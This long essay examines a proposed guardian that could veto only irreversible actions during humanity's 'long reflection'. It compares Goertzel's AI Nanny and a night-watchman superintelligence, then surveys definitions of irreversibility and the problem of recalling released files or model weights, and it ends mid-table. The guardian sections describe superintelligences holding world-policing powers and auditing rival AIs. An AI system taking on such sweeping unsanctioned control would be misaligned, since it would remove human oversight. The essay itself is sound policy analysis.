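# Irreversible Releases: Hazardous Knowledge, Open Model Weights and Self-Replicating Agents under a Veto on Irreversible Actions

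## A guardian that may block only irreversible actions

The long reflection is a proposed period in which humanity would avoid irreversible commitments while it works out what is valuable. Philosophers who favour the idea expect the period to begin once people have brought the risk of extinction and comparable disasters close to zero, and to last at least centuries. One way to protect it from anyone who wanted to act before the reflection was finished is a guardian, a human or artificial authority with a veto, meaning the power to stop an action before it happens. In the most restrained version, the guardian has no other power and may veto only actions that nobody could later undo.

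Some actions fit such a rule badly, such as publishing a finding that makes a weapon easier to build, posting an AI model's full weights online, or releasing a program or organism that copies itself. The act may take only minutes and cause no immediate damage. But the copies soon spread beyond the control of whoever made the first one, and repairing buildings or machines later cannot restore the earlier situation.

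### What the reflection would hold back

The philosopher William MacAskill described the long reflection in a 2018 interview with the 80,000 Hours podcast, which Felix Stocker quotes at length in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* (2020), an essay against the idea. MacAskill imagines that humanity, once safe and with access to far more intelligence and knowledge than today, would spend tens of thousands of years researching what is of value. It would not settle the stars or build civilisation to any one plan in the meantime. He thinks this delay would be trivial if humanity may last for billions of years. Ten thousand years is one part in 100,000 of a billion years. He wants to wait because people have made serious moral errors before. Aristotle devoted his life to such questions and still defended slavery as a precondition of a good life for some people. MacAskill thinks people today likely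 hold beliefs that their descendants will find just as bad, and a civilisation that fixed its course now would make those beliefs permanent.

EA Forum's *Long reflection*, an encyclopaedia entry on the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, collects estimates of how long the reflection would last, from "centuries (or more)" to perhaps a million years. These are guesses about how hard the questions are. They matter to the design of a guardian only because they imply that the arrangement would have to outlast the people who set it up by many generations.

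Another philosopher, Toby Ord, makes this period the second stage of a three-stage strategy for humanity. In *The Precipice* (2020), he estimates a one in six chance of an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity or its long-term potential, in the next hundred years. He argues that humanity should first reduce that risk and keep it low, a condition he calls existential security. The long reflection comes next, and only then does humanity set about fulfilling its potential.

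Ord would let humanity do new things before completing the reflection. Humanity would have to be sufficiently confident of the broad shape of its aims only before "each bold and potentially irreversible action", meaning one that could plausibly fix substantial parts of the future. His examples include genetically improving human biology and giving people the freedom to take on a wide variety of new biological forms. Minor matters can go ahead, and so can steps that people already have strong grounds to think good.

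Ord also proposes that humanity should minimise lock-in, a state in which some feature of the long-term future can no longer change. This means keeping options open, but some options destroy others, most plainly the option of deliberately ending the human race. Humanity could lock in the minimisation of lock-in and nothing else. Ord finds this elegant but thinks two weaker devices would probably work better: a delay before anyone may take a step that destroys other options, or a requirement that a large supermajority approve it. Constitutions and contracts commonly use both. Either would guard against accidental extinction while leaving room for the remote possibility that people come to see, after long thought, that extinction would be for the best. For a guardian, the suggested delay favours a hold, which is a veto that expires on a set date unless someone renews it, over a permanent bar.

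MacAskill now treats the long reflection as one version of a more general idea, viatopia. Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) describes it as an intermediate state of society from which humanity is well placed to reach one of the best possible futures, even though nobody yet knows what that future would look like.

### Two designs for a guardian

Neither MacAskill nor Ord says in these passages who would do the blocking. Two writers on AI have each outlined a machine that might do it, but both gave the machine more tasks than a veto requires.

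In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed a machine that would keep the planet under control while people worked out what kind of Singularity (a transformation of the world by AI far beyond human ability) they wanted. The AI Nanny would be roughly as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above apes, with access to worldwide surveillance and command of a very large force of robots. Its designers would give it fixed goals and a strong inhibition against changing them, and would require it to hand over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years, a number Goertzel calls somewhat arbitrary. If the hard problems were still unsolved by then, he mentions relaunching the nanny for another couple of centuries as one possibility.

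The powers of Goertzel's AI nanny reach far past blocking irreversible acts. One mandate is to help abolish disease, involuntary death and the scarcity of food, water, housing and computers. The mandate closest to a veto is to prevent technologies that would threaten its ability to carry out its other goals, whether or not their effects are irreversible. It would cover a device that jammed the nanny's sensors, even if the device were easy to dismantle. The nanny would be strongly inhibited from doing anything that a strong majority of humans would oppose if they knew of it in advance, and it would have to stay open to the suggestion that it had misread its goals. These constraints on its behaviour don't narrow the range of things it may forbid.

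The second design is newer and narrower. *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, posted on the forum LessWrong in 2026, proposes an artificial superintelligence (ASI) named after the night-watchman state, a term the philosopher Robert Nozick popularised for a minimal government that protects people from violence and theft and keeps a monopoly on force. The proposal assumes that people know how to build an ASI that reliably pursues the aims they give it, and that the great powers, perhaps the United States and China, agree on its duties in advance. The watchman would prevent invasions, genocide and large-scale bioterrorism, and leave individual murders to the ordinary police. If an army were about to cross a border, the watchman would first tell the army's government that the attack could not succeed. If the warning failed, it would destroy the army's weapons without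 injuring anyone.

Several of the watchman's other duties resemble the restrained guardian's single task. The watchman would stop a country from sending probes to colonise a large part of the universe under some early bargain. The author compares this to an imagined treaty of 1700 in which England gave the other powers Canada and received the rest of the galaxy. The signatories could not have known what they were giving up and had no standing to speak for people born since. The watchman would also act against other kinds of lock-in, such as a dictatorship that uses AI to make itself permanent. It would also block or audit rival superintelligences. A guardian with only a veto might have to do the same, because a stronger machine with other aims could end its veto power.

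The watchman's other proposed powers go beyond blocking irreversible actions. It would act against an invasion because it is aggression, without checking which of its effects were permanent. An occupying army can withdraw, although the people it killed stay dead. The watchman would also prevent underhand negotiating tactics such as extortion, even though states can renegotiate a bad bargain. It might even trade in the world economy to pay for its own improvement. One reader who commented on the post thought that no major nation would give up invasion as a last resort, and that most negotiation is underhand in some sense. Another, who had independently arrived at a similar "Guardian AI", would have limited it to self-improving AI and self-replicating weapons, and warned that general peacekeeping makes the idea much thornier.

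### The case for a narrow veto

The argument for letting a guardian block only irreversible actions is that people can usually correct their other mistakes once they see what went wrong. A bad tax or a badly planned city may do great harm, but a later generation can replace it. Ord, in passages quoted by the economist Robin Hanson in *Long Reflection Is Crazy Bad Idea* (2021), says that humanity relies heavily on trial and error, which does not work for existential risk. A catastrophe of that kind leaves no second attempt. A guardian is therefore worth having where correction fails, but elsewhere it would only substitute its own judgement for that of people who could have learned from the result.

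A guardian with so narrow a task also needs less power. It issues no positive orders, and it does not have to run an economy or choose between two constitutions that people could later amend. Its errors should also tend to be less harmful. If it blocks a harmless action by mistake, people can usually take that action later, whereas an irreversible action that it wrongly allows cannot be undone. This is an argument from option value, the worth of keeping a choice open until more is known. The argument has limits because some chances expire. A patient who dies while a new treatment waits for clearance has suffered a loss as irreversible as anything the guardian prevents. Ord nonetheless guesses that limited powers are better for institutions too. He would rather have "the bare minimum of internationally binding constraints" than a single world state, which he fears could raise existential risk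 through global totalitarianism or by locking in bad values.

Even a narrow veto may require wide surveillance, because the guardian has to know what people are preparing to do before they do it. In the night-watchman proposal, preparations for an invasion are easy to see and preparations for bioterrorism somewhat harder. One commenter there suggested investigators who would enforce only a ban on self-replicating weapons but could search more widely than the police. If the investigators were AI systems, their operators could erase their memories afterwards so that only the official report survived. The reply was that people have no reason to trust a promise that such searches serve one purpose, and that the precedent would tempt whoever held the power next. Some laboratories might welcome mutual inspections by consent, but these help little when the dangerous thing is cheap and easy to make,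 because the guardian then has more places to watch.

### World government and permanent rule

Hanson doubts that anyone could enforce a reflection without unacceptable sacrifices. He argues that many small local choices in the modern world move together because people share expectations and copy one another. Within a few decades, these choices add up to a change so broad and deep that reversing it would take enormous resources, even where reversal is possible in principle. Such irreversible changes are common. Preventing them for centuries would require far stronger and more intrusive coordination than preventing nuclear war or pandemics, and would amount to world government.

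How strongly this counts against a guardian depends on which changes the guardian treats as irreversible. If they include the slow drift of languages, cities and family life, Hanson is right, and it is doubtful that even a world government could stop it. But the steps Ord wants to postpone are bold, identifiable actions that somebody is about to take. Hanson accepts that people might slow change in a few limited areas for limited times, which is close to what a narrow veto would do.

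It is tempting, however, to widen the guardian's scope. A guardian that set out to prevent domination in general would end up regulating births and immigration, even though no single birth or border crossing is a bold and irreversible action. In *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* (2022), the forum writer Larks quotes a passage from MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, which warns that one culture might come to dominate all others and suggests that international rules might have to keep any single country from becoming too populous. Larks replies that the United States and its allies may already be strong enough to conquer the world, so a reflection starting tomorrow might have to begin by halting American immigration.

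Hanson also objects that the reflection might never end. People who grew up in a static world of discussion might come to see it as proper and even ideal, and if leaving required a strong consensus, a small group could block every proposal to leave. This objection applies particularly to Ord's supermajority, which protects humanity from rash extinction but would let a minority prolong the reflection if ending it also required a supermajority. An expiring hold instead requires those who want the restriction to continue to win its renewal.

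Stocker argues that eliminating the risk of nuclear war would require a radically different political order, perhaps a global government or one power with a monopoly on nuclear weapons. Humanity would then have to decide whether to create such an order before the reflection that is supposed to examine decisions of that kind. He makes the same point about enhancing human intelligence and about extending lifespans so that the people who begin the reflection live to see it end. He also argues that if the first group to explore the galaxy gains an immense prize, it may be rational for that group to break the reflection early. Others who foresee this will expect the reflection to fail and have even less reason to keep to it. Stocker concludes that only authoritarian institutions could hold the arrangement together. His claim that the chance of completion would fall to zero is too strong, because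 a group that expects a guardian to stop its ship before launch gains nothing by racing. But this answer assumes the powerful enforcer that he says would be needed, and the decision to create one comes before the reflection starts.

The designers of the two guardians concede much of this. Goertzel said that an AI Nanny would "sort of" require a world government. Either one party would install it without asking the rest, or the most powerful governments would have to cooperate more closely than they do now. When asked what would happen if somebody noticed a fatal flaw soon after the launch, when nobody could undo it, he replied only "Oops." A consensus of the major powers could amend the night watchman's duties or retire it. Its author worries that a text naming the United States and China could preserve their role long after either country had ceased to matter, and wants the conditions written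 without names. A commenter pointed out a subtler form of lock-in. War is now the last resort in every negotiation between states, and once a guardian has abolished it, much depends on what each side gets if talks fail. On Earth the answer might be existing property rights, but nobody owns anything in space yet, so the founders would have to settle at the start a kind of question they had hoped to leave for later.

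Defenders of the reflection mostly reply by comparing it with the alternatives. In *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, a 2021 discussion on the EA Forum, one participant agreed that the picture is rather dystopian but still preferred an endless reflection to destruction by AI or to a future in which economic pressure reshapes human values without limit. They also doubted that people would find a static society so hard to bear, since most of human history was static compared with the last two centuries. This is a fair answer to someone who thinks any reflection is worse than none, but it doesn't help much in choosing between a strong guardian and a weak one. The objections are a reason to prefer the weak one, because a guardian that may block fewer acts needs less government and locks in less by existing.

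### A paper, a file and a thing that copies itself

A guardian that may block only irreversible actions needs to know which actions are irreversible, and the word is hardest to apply to releases. A release makes information, a tool or something that copies itself available beyond the control of whoever had it.

The simplest release is a paper. Once readers have learned the method or result it describes, withdrawing the paper does not remove that knowledge from their heads or files.

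The second is a file of model weights. A current AI model consists largely of numbers called weights, often many billions of them, which its developers adjust during training until the model responds as they want. The weights contain most of the results of that training. Many developers keep the file on their own machines and let customers send questions to the model, so they can still refuse a customer, change the model or switch it off. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the file, so anyone can download it and run the model on their own hardware. The developer can later take down the download page but cannot delete the copies other people have made.

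The third is a thing that replicates, meaning that it makes copies of itself that can also replicate. A computer worm does this when it moves from one machine to the next, and a microbe does it when it multiplies in a host. Unlike a paper or a file of weights, which spreads because people choose to pass it on, a replicator can spread without anyone choosing to spread it, and even against its maker's wishes.

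One can reasonably argue that the guardian's rule does not cover these acts. Publication itself destroys nothing and abolishes no law, every individual copy can in principle disappear, and most people who obtain one will do no harm with it. The opposing argument is that nobody can recall a release once it has spread, that is, bring every copy back under control or destroy it, so the world cannot return to a state in which outsiders lacked what was released. This reading is awkward because it applies equally to a recipe for a pathogen and to a new argument in ethics, and the reflection depends on people being free to publish arguments.

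The two existing designs avoid the question because they have other powers. The AI Nanny could forbid a threatening technology during development, long before there was anything to release. The night watchman could audit a dangerous model during training and could stop the bioterrorist whether or not the method was already in print. A guardian with only a veto on irreversible actions has none of these powers. It may stop the paper, the upload or the launch only if "irreversible" in its rule covers a small act, harmless in itself, whose copies nobody can call back.

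## Physical and institutional definitions of irreversibility

Drafters of environmental treaties and laws have used the word "irreversible" for decades without settling what it means. In the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments agreed that where there are threats of "serious or irreversible damage", a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* lists the meaning of that phrase among the questions the declaration leaves open. Officials can tolerate the vagueness because the declaration also covers serious damage, which they can act on without agreeing whether it is permanent. A guardian that may block only irreversible actions has no such alternative, so the extent of its power depends on how "irreversible" is defined.

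Three cases show how the definitions differ. A dam floods a river valley. A fish that lived only in that river dies out. A country adopts an entrenched constitution, which is designed to be much harder to change than an ordinary law.

### Relative and categorical irreversibility

Scientists who study environmental change mostly leave irreversibility undefined as well. Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues (2024), in *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes*, screened the full text of 996 articles and found 91 in which irreversibility or reversibility was important to the argument. Of these, 74.7% gave no definition. Another 319 articles used the words only in passing, and 38.1% of those contained a warning. Buhr and colleagues conclude that researchers in this field use the word both to describe a change and to judge it, whereas the physics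 term it comes from only describes.

Buhr and colleagues found two senses in use. In the relative sense, a change is irreversible on some scale that matters to people, such as a human lifetime, but may reverse itself over a longer period. In the categorical sense, no reversal is possible. The dam is irreversible at most in the relative sense, because rivers outlast concrete. So is the constitution, because no law of nature keeps it in force. The extinction of the fish is the standard example of the categorical sense, but Buhr and colleagues note that some people claim "de-extinction" technology will bring lost species back, so even this apparently absolute limit may depend partly on what people can do and want to do.

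The relative sense needs a stated period, and about half of the 91 articles (54.9%) gave one in decades, centuries or millennia. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, has changed how it sets this period. In the glossary of its fifth assessment report, a disturbed state is irreversible if natural recovery takes substantially longer than the system took to reach that state. The sixth report instead compares the recovery time with "the time scale of interest". If a reservoir fills in one year and the valley would need ten years to recover after a breach, the flooding is irreversible under the fifth report's definition but reversible under the sixth's when the time scale of interest is centuries.

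Neither of the IPCC's definitions suits a guardian, because both count only recovery through natural processes. That restriction makes sense for an ice sheet, which nobody knows how to rebuild. But a demolition crew could remove the dam in a season or two, and the definitions don't count that as recovery. They also don't apply to the constitution, which has no natural state to return to.

The period of interest is also hard to choose, because on the IPCC's newer definition a longer period makes fewer things irreversible. Two influential papers on climate tipping points, which Buhr and colleagues discuss, separate a "political time horizon" of less than a century from an "ethical" one of 1,000 or 10,000 years. A guardian of the long reflection would presumably use the ethical horizon. But if a neglected dam would crumble within 1,000 years, a guardian with a horizon of 10,000 years would have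 to call it reversible, although some forty generations would live beside it. The horizon therefore has to reflect how long people can tolerate the changed state, which may be much shorter than the reflection itself.

### Physics, medicine and economics

The philosopher Neil Manson (2007), in *The Concept of Irreversibility*, distinguished thermodynamic, medical and economic senses of "irreversibility". For each sense, he identified what kinds of things the word applies to and whether it only describes them or also partly evaluates them.

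Thermodynamics, the physics of heat and energy, deals with processes that run only one way by themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thermodynamic Asymmetry in Time* gives the examples of heat flowing from hot to cold and the smell of coffee spreading through a room, neither of which happens in reverse. Physicists use the word "irreversible" in different senses, and *Three Concepts of Irreversibility and Three Versions of the Second Law* separates three. The differences hardly matter for a guardian. Apart from the energy needed to erase data, thermodynamics is of little use to it, because every large process in the real world is irreversible in the thermodynamic sense, whether it is pouring concrete for a dam or boiling water for tea.

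The same problem arises without physics. In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2008) observes that every loss is in a sense irreversible because time is linear. Someone who plays tennis this afternoon instead of working never gets the afternoon back. A government that builds a highway in May can later tear it up, but it can't recover the chance to use the land differently that month. Whether an act is irreversible therefore depends on how one describes it. Any act is irreversible under a narrow enough description, so a guardian that could choose the description could block anything.

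The medical sense is more selective. Doctors ordinarily call an injury irreversible when neither healing nor treatment will restore the lost function, so an injury can become reversible when somebody invents a treatment. This sense also depends on an idea of health, the condition to which a patient ought to return. That idea applies fairly well to a river, because ecologists can compare its fish and water flow with an earlier record. It is harder to apply to a constitution, because people who disagree about whether an entrenched text helped or harmed the country will also disagree about which earlier condition was healthy.

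In economics, an irreversible investment is a sunk cost, money that the investor cannot get back. Buying a bond is reversible because the buyer can sell it again. Buying office equipment is only partly reversible because it usually resells for much less than its price. The dam is irreversible in this sense because dams have no resale market, but so are a fish ladder and almost all other spending on protection. Sunstein notes that this divides economists on climate policy. Emissions accumulate in the atmosphere and are hard to remove, which favours acting early, but the money spent on cutting them cannot be recovered, which favours waiting until more is known.

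### Option value with numbers

Economists have a precise account of why irreversibility matters. As Sunstein recounts, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher asked in 1974 whether to keep a virgin redwood forest for recreation or open it to clear-cut logging. They argued that if nobody yet knows what the forest is worth and logging would destroy it permanently, the expected benefit of logging should be reduced to account for the lost options. The case for a narrow veto on irreversible actions also relies on the value of keeping options open.

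If the example is the dam instead of the loggers, the gain in the first period is 10. In the second period the dam brings either a further gain of 40 or a loss of 60, with equal chances, and nobody finds out which until the first period is over.

- If the builders can never remove the dam, building it now is worth 10 + ½ × 40 − ½ × 60 = 0.
- If they wait, they give up the early 10, learn which case they are in, and build only in the good one. Waiting is worth ½ × 40 = 20.
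- If they build now and can remove the dam for 5, they collect the 10, keep the 40 in the good case and pay 5 in the bad one. This is worth 10 + ½ × 40 − ½ × 5 = 27.5.

Building the dam permanently and never building it are each worth 0, so a planner who compared only those two options would have no reason to prefer either. The ability to wait adds 20. The right to remove the dam cheaply adds even more, because it lets the builders learn without giving up the early gain.

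The example also shows that irreversibility in economics is a matter of degree. If removing the dam costs c, building now is worth 30 − c/2. This equals the value of waiting when c is 20, so building is better only if removal costs less than that. At 60 the right to remove the dam is worthless, because removing it costs as much as putting up with it. The value of building falls steadily as c rises to 60, without a jump, so a rule that calls the dam irreversible above some removal cost has to choose that figure. The right figure also depends on the early gain. If the early gain were 25 instead of 10, then for any removal cost up to 50, building at once would be at least as good as waiting. If it were more than 30, building at once would be better even if the dam could never be removed.

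Fisher, whom Sunstein quotes, later stated three conditions for this premium on reversible choices. The costs and benefits must be uncertain, there must be some prospect that the uncertainty will shrink with time, and at least one of the alternatives must be irreversible. In the dam example, waiting is worth 0 if the builder learns nothing before the second period, because the builder would then expect to lose 10 by building and so would not build. *The irreversibility effect in environmental decisionmaking* (2007) finds that the premium holds more widely than economists had recognised, but that it fails when people are very unwilling to accept less in one period in exchange for more in another.

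This account supports a guardian of the long reflection, because the reflection exists so that people can learn. It fits the other two cases less well. No payment brings back the fish, so c is infinite and the model implies caution, provided that people expect to learn more about what the fish is worth. If they are already certain that it is worth little, keeping it has no option value in the model. People who entrench a constitution raise c on purpose. Sunstein calls the benefit "precommitment value" and compares it with Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast because he knew he would want to steer towards the Sirens. A country may reasonably want to make some things difficult for its future majorities. Flexibility has value in the model because later decisions are better informed, but people entrench a constitution when they fear that later decisions will be worse.

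### Losses without a substitute

Sunstein's other conception of irreversibility, which he takes from environmental ethics, is the loss of something qualitatively distinctive that nothing else can replace. When people call an extinction irreversible, they usually mean this as well as the loss of a useful option. A species, a beach and a friendship each have their own kind of value, and someone who saw any of them as equivalent to a sum of money would have misunderstood it. Their value is not infinite, however, and people will spend only a limited amount to protect a rare animal.

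The fish is irreplaceable in this way even if its disappearance surprises nobody and closes off no useful choice. The dam is harder to classify. Sunstein cites the view that people value a wild river partly for its origins and history, so an artificial watercourse would not replace it. Someone who holds that view may think that a river dammed and later freed is no longer the same river. Whether a constitution has a substitute depends mostly on what people revere, since a country that restores its old text word for word cannot easily recreate two centuries of unbroken loyalty to it.

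This conception explains why some losses should trouble people more than their price suggests, but as Sunstein says, it recommends no particular course of action. On its own it is far too broad for a veto, because every old tree and every village dance is unique. Sunstein's remedy is to require that a loss be large as well as permanent. Losing a wisdom tooth or a very small forest with no wildlife is irreversible, but neither loss justifies a special principle to prevent it. However, once the guardian has to judge how much a loss matters, it is weighing values, which a narrow veto was supposed to leave to everyone else.

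### Reachable states

Researchers in AI safety needed a definition that a machine could calculate. A robot that carries a box across a room ought not to break a vase on the way, and its designers cannot list every such accident in advance. At the AI laboratory DeepMind, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, measured side effects by the situations that a machine could still bring about afterwards. They define the reachability of a state y from a state x as

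R(x; y) = max E[γᴺ]

Here N is the number of steps from x to y, E is the average over chance events, and "max" picks the best plan. The discount factor γ is above 0 and at most 1. If γ is 0.9, a state that is certain to be reached in three steps scores about 0.73. If γ is 1, distance doesn't matter, and R is the probability that the best plan ever reaches y. An act is irreversible if it reduces the reachability of the earlier state to 0.

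The simplest penalty on a machine would be 1 − R, which the paper calls unreachability. But a machine that breaks one vase has already made the earlier state unreachable and incurred the full penalty of 1, so it has no reason to spare the next ninety-nine. Krakovna and colleagues therefore proposed relative reachability, which measures how much harder each possible state has become to reach than it would have been from some baseline, and averages these losses. States that have become easier to reach count as 0.

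The valley shows the difference. It has four possible states, because the dam may be present or absent and the fish may be alive or extinct. People can reach all four from the untouched valley. With γ = 1, the two penalties are as follows.

| What has happened | States still reachable | Unreachability | Relative reachability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removable dam, fish survives | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Removable dam, fish extinct | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
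| Permanent dam, fish survives | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Permanent dam, fish extinct | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |

Krakovna and colleagues tested the penalties on a simple learning program in small grid worlds. In one, the program had to push a box out of its way without jamming it in a corner. The plain unreachability penalty failed there with every baseline they tried. Relative reachability succeeded in all the worlds with a suitable baseline, although they do not claim to have solved the whole problem.

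The choice of baseline matters as much for a guardian as for a robot. If the baseline is the world as it was at the start, a machine has reason to prevent every irreversible change, including those that other people cause. In one test world, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a customer, and a machine with this baseline takes the dish off the belt because eating is irreversible. The researchers treat this as a malfunction. A guardian can't fix it by ignoring what other people do, because its whole job is to stop their irreversible acts. It can instead compare the world after an act with the world as it would have become without that act. If the fish was dying out anyway, the dam did not cause its extinction. The comparison must also look ahead, because an act's effects can be delayed. A vase just placed on a moving belt is still whole, and the fish may survive for years after the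 dam closes. Krakovna and colleagues handle such delays by projecting both versions of the future forward and comparing them throughout.

They also explain why they chose a penalty over a prohibition. A machine that may never make the starting state unreachable cannot make an omelette, however much anyone wants one, because that requires breaking eggs. A penalty lets a large enough benefit outweigh the damage. A veto works like a prohibition, so its definition of irreversibility has to exclude acceptable changes such as breaking eggs.

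Reachability also gives a strange result for the constitution. The formula uses the best available plan, whatever that plan involves. Even if the text forbids its own amendment, a revolution or a foreign army could restore the previous constitution, so the earlier state remains reachable. Discounting gives slow routes less weight but does not account for bloodshed.

### A bucket of water

The valley had four states only because the example recorded two facts about it and ignored the rest. Stuart Armstrong's short post *Reversible changes* (2019) shows that such a choice can determine whether an action counts as reversible. A robot has to cross a shallow pool, and its fastest route would knock a bucket of water from the edge into the pool. The water in the bucket has a slightly different balance of salts from the pool water. If people care only about having roughly that much water in the bucket,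 the robot can undo the spill by refilling it from the pool. If someone has balanced the salts for an industrial process, restoring them would take a lot of difficult work. If the bucket holds the water from the last bath of someone's late husband, nothing can restore it.

The physical event is the same in each version, but the versions differ in which later states people would accept as the same as the earlier one. Armstrong does not think the robot can avoid the problem by always leaving the bucket alone, because almost every action is irreversible for somebody with unusual enough wishes, and a robot that avoided all such actions would never move.

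Some readers looked for a measure that did not depend on human judgement. One suggested measuring a change by its later physical consequences, so that the spill matters if the wrong salts would make a nuclear reactor explode, but not if the water was going into the pool anyway. Armstrong replied that human ideas of what is similar enough do not follow such measures, as the widow's bath water shows. Krakovna, who joined the discussion, thought that a designer could weight some states more heavily than others, and that a machine might infer the weights from how people have already arranged their surroundings. She and Armstrong ended up agreeing that a measure of irreversibility needs some information about what people value, but less than a complete account of their values, because people with very different values can agree that a particular change is minor.

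A guardian of the long reflection must know which features of the world people would want back before it can say what is irreversible, but the reflection exists because people do not yet know what is valuable. The partial agreement that Armstrong describes reduces this problem. People who disagree about nearly everything else can agree that a species still exists only if it has living members, and that a drained valley counts as restored even if its pebbles lie in different places. They would find it harder to agree whether a laboratory copy of the lost fish is the same species, or whether a country that has readopted its old constitution has the old constitution back. Someone has to decide such questions, and in doing so will determine much of what the guardian may block.

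### Changing an institution back

Physical irreversibility means that nobody can restore the earlier material state. This definition covers the fish but not the constitution, whose text would be easy to replace. The constitution stays in place because a replacement would have no force until people agreed to it. A law, power or arrangement is institutionally irreversible if no available procedure can change it back without an unacceptable burden.

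A procedure is available if the people who want the change could actually use it. A constitution that can be amended only with the votes of three-quarters of a parliament is hard to change but not irreversible, because the procedure exists. If a clause forbids its own amendment, no procedure exists for changing it. A ruler who permanently cancels elections also removes the procedure, even if the text on amendments stays the same. Revolution does not count as a procedure, because it works by breaking the existing ones. This avoids the odd result that reachability gave.

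Using a procedure to change an arrangement often becomes harder with time, as people build their lives around the arrangement. For instance, the difficulty of switching languages can keep a population using one long after the reasons for adopting it have gone, even though no law prevents the switch. Whether the burden of a change is acceptable depends on who would bear it and who judges, so this definition contains a value judgement, as the bucket example does.

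A dam can become irreversible in this way before it is finished. The US National Environmental Policy Act requires officials to study a project's environmental effects before they commit to it. In a 1989 case that Sunstein discusses at length, Stephen Breyer, then an appeals court judge, argued that the harm of deciding without this study is an added risk to the environment, because officials are much less willing to tear down something they have largely built, whatever a later study finds. Although a half-built dam is easier to demolish than a finished one, officials' reluctance to order the demolition justifies stopping construction well before the river is affected.

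So an act can be irreversible in one of these ways and reversible in the other. Parliament could repeal every law that led to the extinction of the fish, but this would not bring the fish back. The entrenched constitution is physically easy to change but may last for centuries. A dam that supplies a city with water could in principle be removed, but no government would dare to do it. Founding a guardian under a charter that nobody could amend would be institutionally irreversible, like the entrenched constitution.

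### Act, state and harm

Part of the confusion is simply that scientists use the word "irreversible" for different things. Buhr and colleagues found them applying it to changes, the points at which changes happen, their effects and the states they involve. It helps a guardian to distinguish the act, the resulting state and the harm to people or other creatures. For the dam, the act is closing the gates, the state is a flooded valley, and the harm includes the loss of fish and the displacement of families.

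Closing a dam's gates is always irreversible as an event, because opening them again does not change the fact that they were closed. The resulting state, a flooded valley, is reversible if the valley can drain and recover. The harm may outlast the state. If the builders removed the dam after ten years and restored the valley, a fish species that the dam had wiped out would still be extinct. Similarly, a country can repeal an unjust constitutional clause and release the people imprisoned under it, but it cannot give them back the years they lost. A state can also be permanent without doing harm, as when global temperature rises permanently but by too little for anyone to notice.

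If the guardian's rule covered acts as events, it would apply to everything anyone does. A rule about harms would apply to nearly as much, because every death is irreversible, and would make the guardian responsible for road safety and ordinary murder. Of the three, only a rule about states stays narrow. Under that rule, the guardian could leave a single drowning to the local courts, as long as the list of features that have to be recoverable does not include every individual life. But the rule would also exclude a great deal of lasting harm that leaves the wider state of the world recoverable.

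The closest equivalent to a hold in existing law is the preliminary injunction, which stops an action while a case continues. In the United States, the person seeking one must normally show that irreparable harm is likely without it. *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (Sunstein, 2018) describes a loss as irreparable if nothing can restore the earlier situation, if what can be done is not enough, or perhaps if outsiders can never know whether it is enough. For years, some US appeals courts presumed such harm in environmental cases. The Supreme Court rejected that presumption in 1987 and told judges to balance the harms on both sides, but added that environmental injury is often permanent and that money can seldom make up for it.

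Even the courts that had presumed irreparable harm made an exception when an injunction would itself irreparably damage the environment. Sunstein explains that they would not close a logging road if foresters needed it to remove diseased trees before the infection spread through a national forest. A guardian that considered only whether the logging was irreversible, and not the irreversible effects of its own veto, would have had to block the removal of the diseased trees.

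## Informational irreversibility and the problem of recalling every copy

When a laboratory posts a secret method on its website, it changes who has the method but not the environment, buildings or laws. The definitions of physical and institutional irreversibility therefore don't cover this change. A release is informationally irreversible if nobody can restore the situation in which outsiders lacked the knowledge or tool.

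A release is an odd kind of loss because what is lost is the absence of something. Reversing it means removing every copy of a thing that now exists, whereas reversing the extinction of a fish means producing a fish. Success is therefore hard to check. One living member proves that a species survives, but nobody can show that the last copy of a file is gone. Sunstein suggests that a loss may be irreparable if outsiders can never know whether the remedy was enough, and this applies to almost every recall.

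The definition also depends on who the outsiders are. A company that emails a confidential file to one wrong address may get trustworthy confirmation that the recipient has deleted it, which for practical purposes restores the earlier situation. If the company posts the same file on a public page, it doesn't know whom to ask to delete it.

### The energy needed to erase a file

Physicists also describe some operations on information as irreversible, but they mean nearly the opposite of a release. For them the irreversible step is erasure, because someone who finds a blank memory cannot work out what it used to hold. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasure has a minimum energy cost per bit of

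E = kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, about 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, T is the absolute temperature and ln 2 is about 0.693. At 300 K, a warm room, the minimum is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit. A one-terabyte file has 8 × 10¹² bits, so erasing it takes at least about 2.3 × 10⁻⁸ joules. The same energy would lift a one-milligram grain of sand about two millimetres.

Laboratory tests support the principle. In *Information and thermodynamics* (2015), Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto describe a one-bit memory they built from a single microscopic particle that could rest in either of two neighbouring hollows, representing 0 and 1. They erased the bit by driving the particle into a chosen hollow, wherever it had started. As they slowed the erasure, the average heat it gave off settled at Landauer's minimum. *High-precision test of Landauer's principle in a feedback trap* (2014) confirmed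 the minimum with a different kind of trap. However, the average work can fall below kT ln 2 if one hollow is larger than the other, according to *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (2025), a review of the field.

Real computers use far more energy than this, about a billion times the minimum per operation according to one 2012 estimate. Even at that rate, erasing a terabyte would take about 23 joules, and erasing a million copies of it would take about 6.4 kilowatt-hours, roughly what an electric oven uses in three hours.

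Copies can be physically erased, but a recall fails because nobody can find every copy, or because the people who find one have no right or power to delete it. Nobody can tell what is on a memory stick in a drawer just by looking at it. Its owner may have obtained the file lawfully, or may live in a country whose courts ignore the request to delete it.

### Why 99 per cent is not enough

In a simple model, searchers have the same independent chance q of destroying each of N copies of a file. The chance that they destroy every copy is qᴺ, which falls quickly as N grows. The results below assume that q is 0.99, which is generous.

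| Copies | Chance of destroying them all | Average number left |
|---|---|---|
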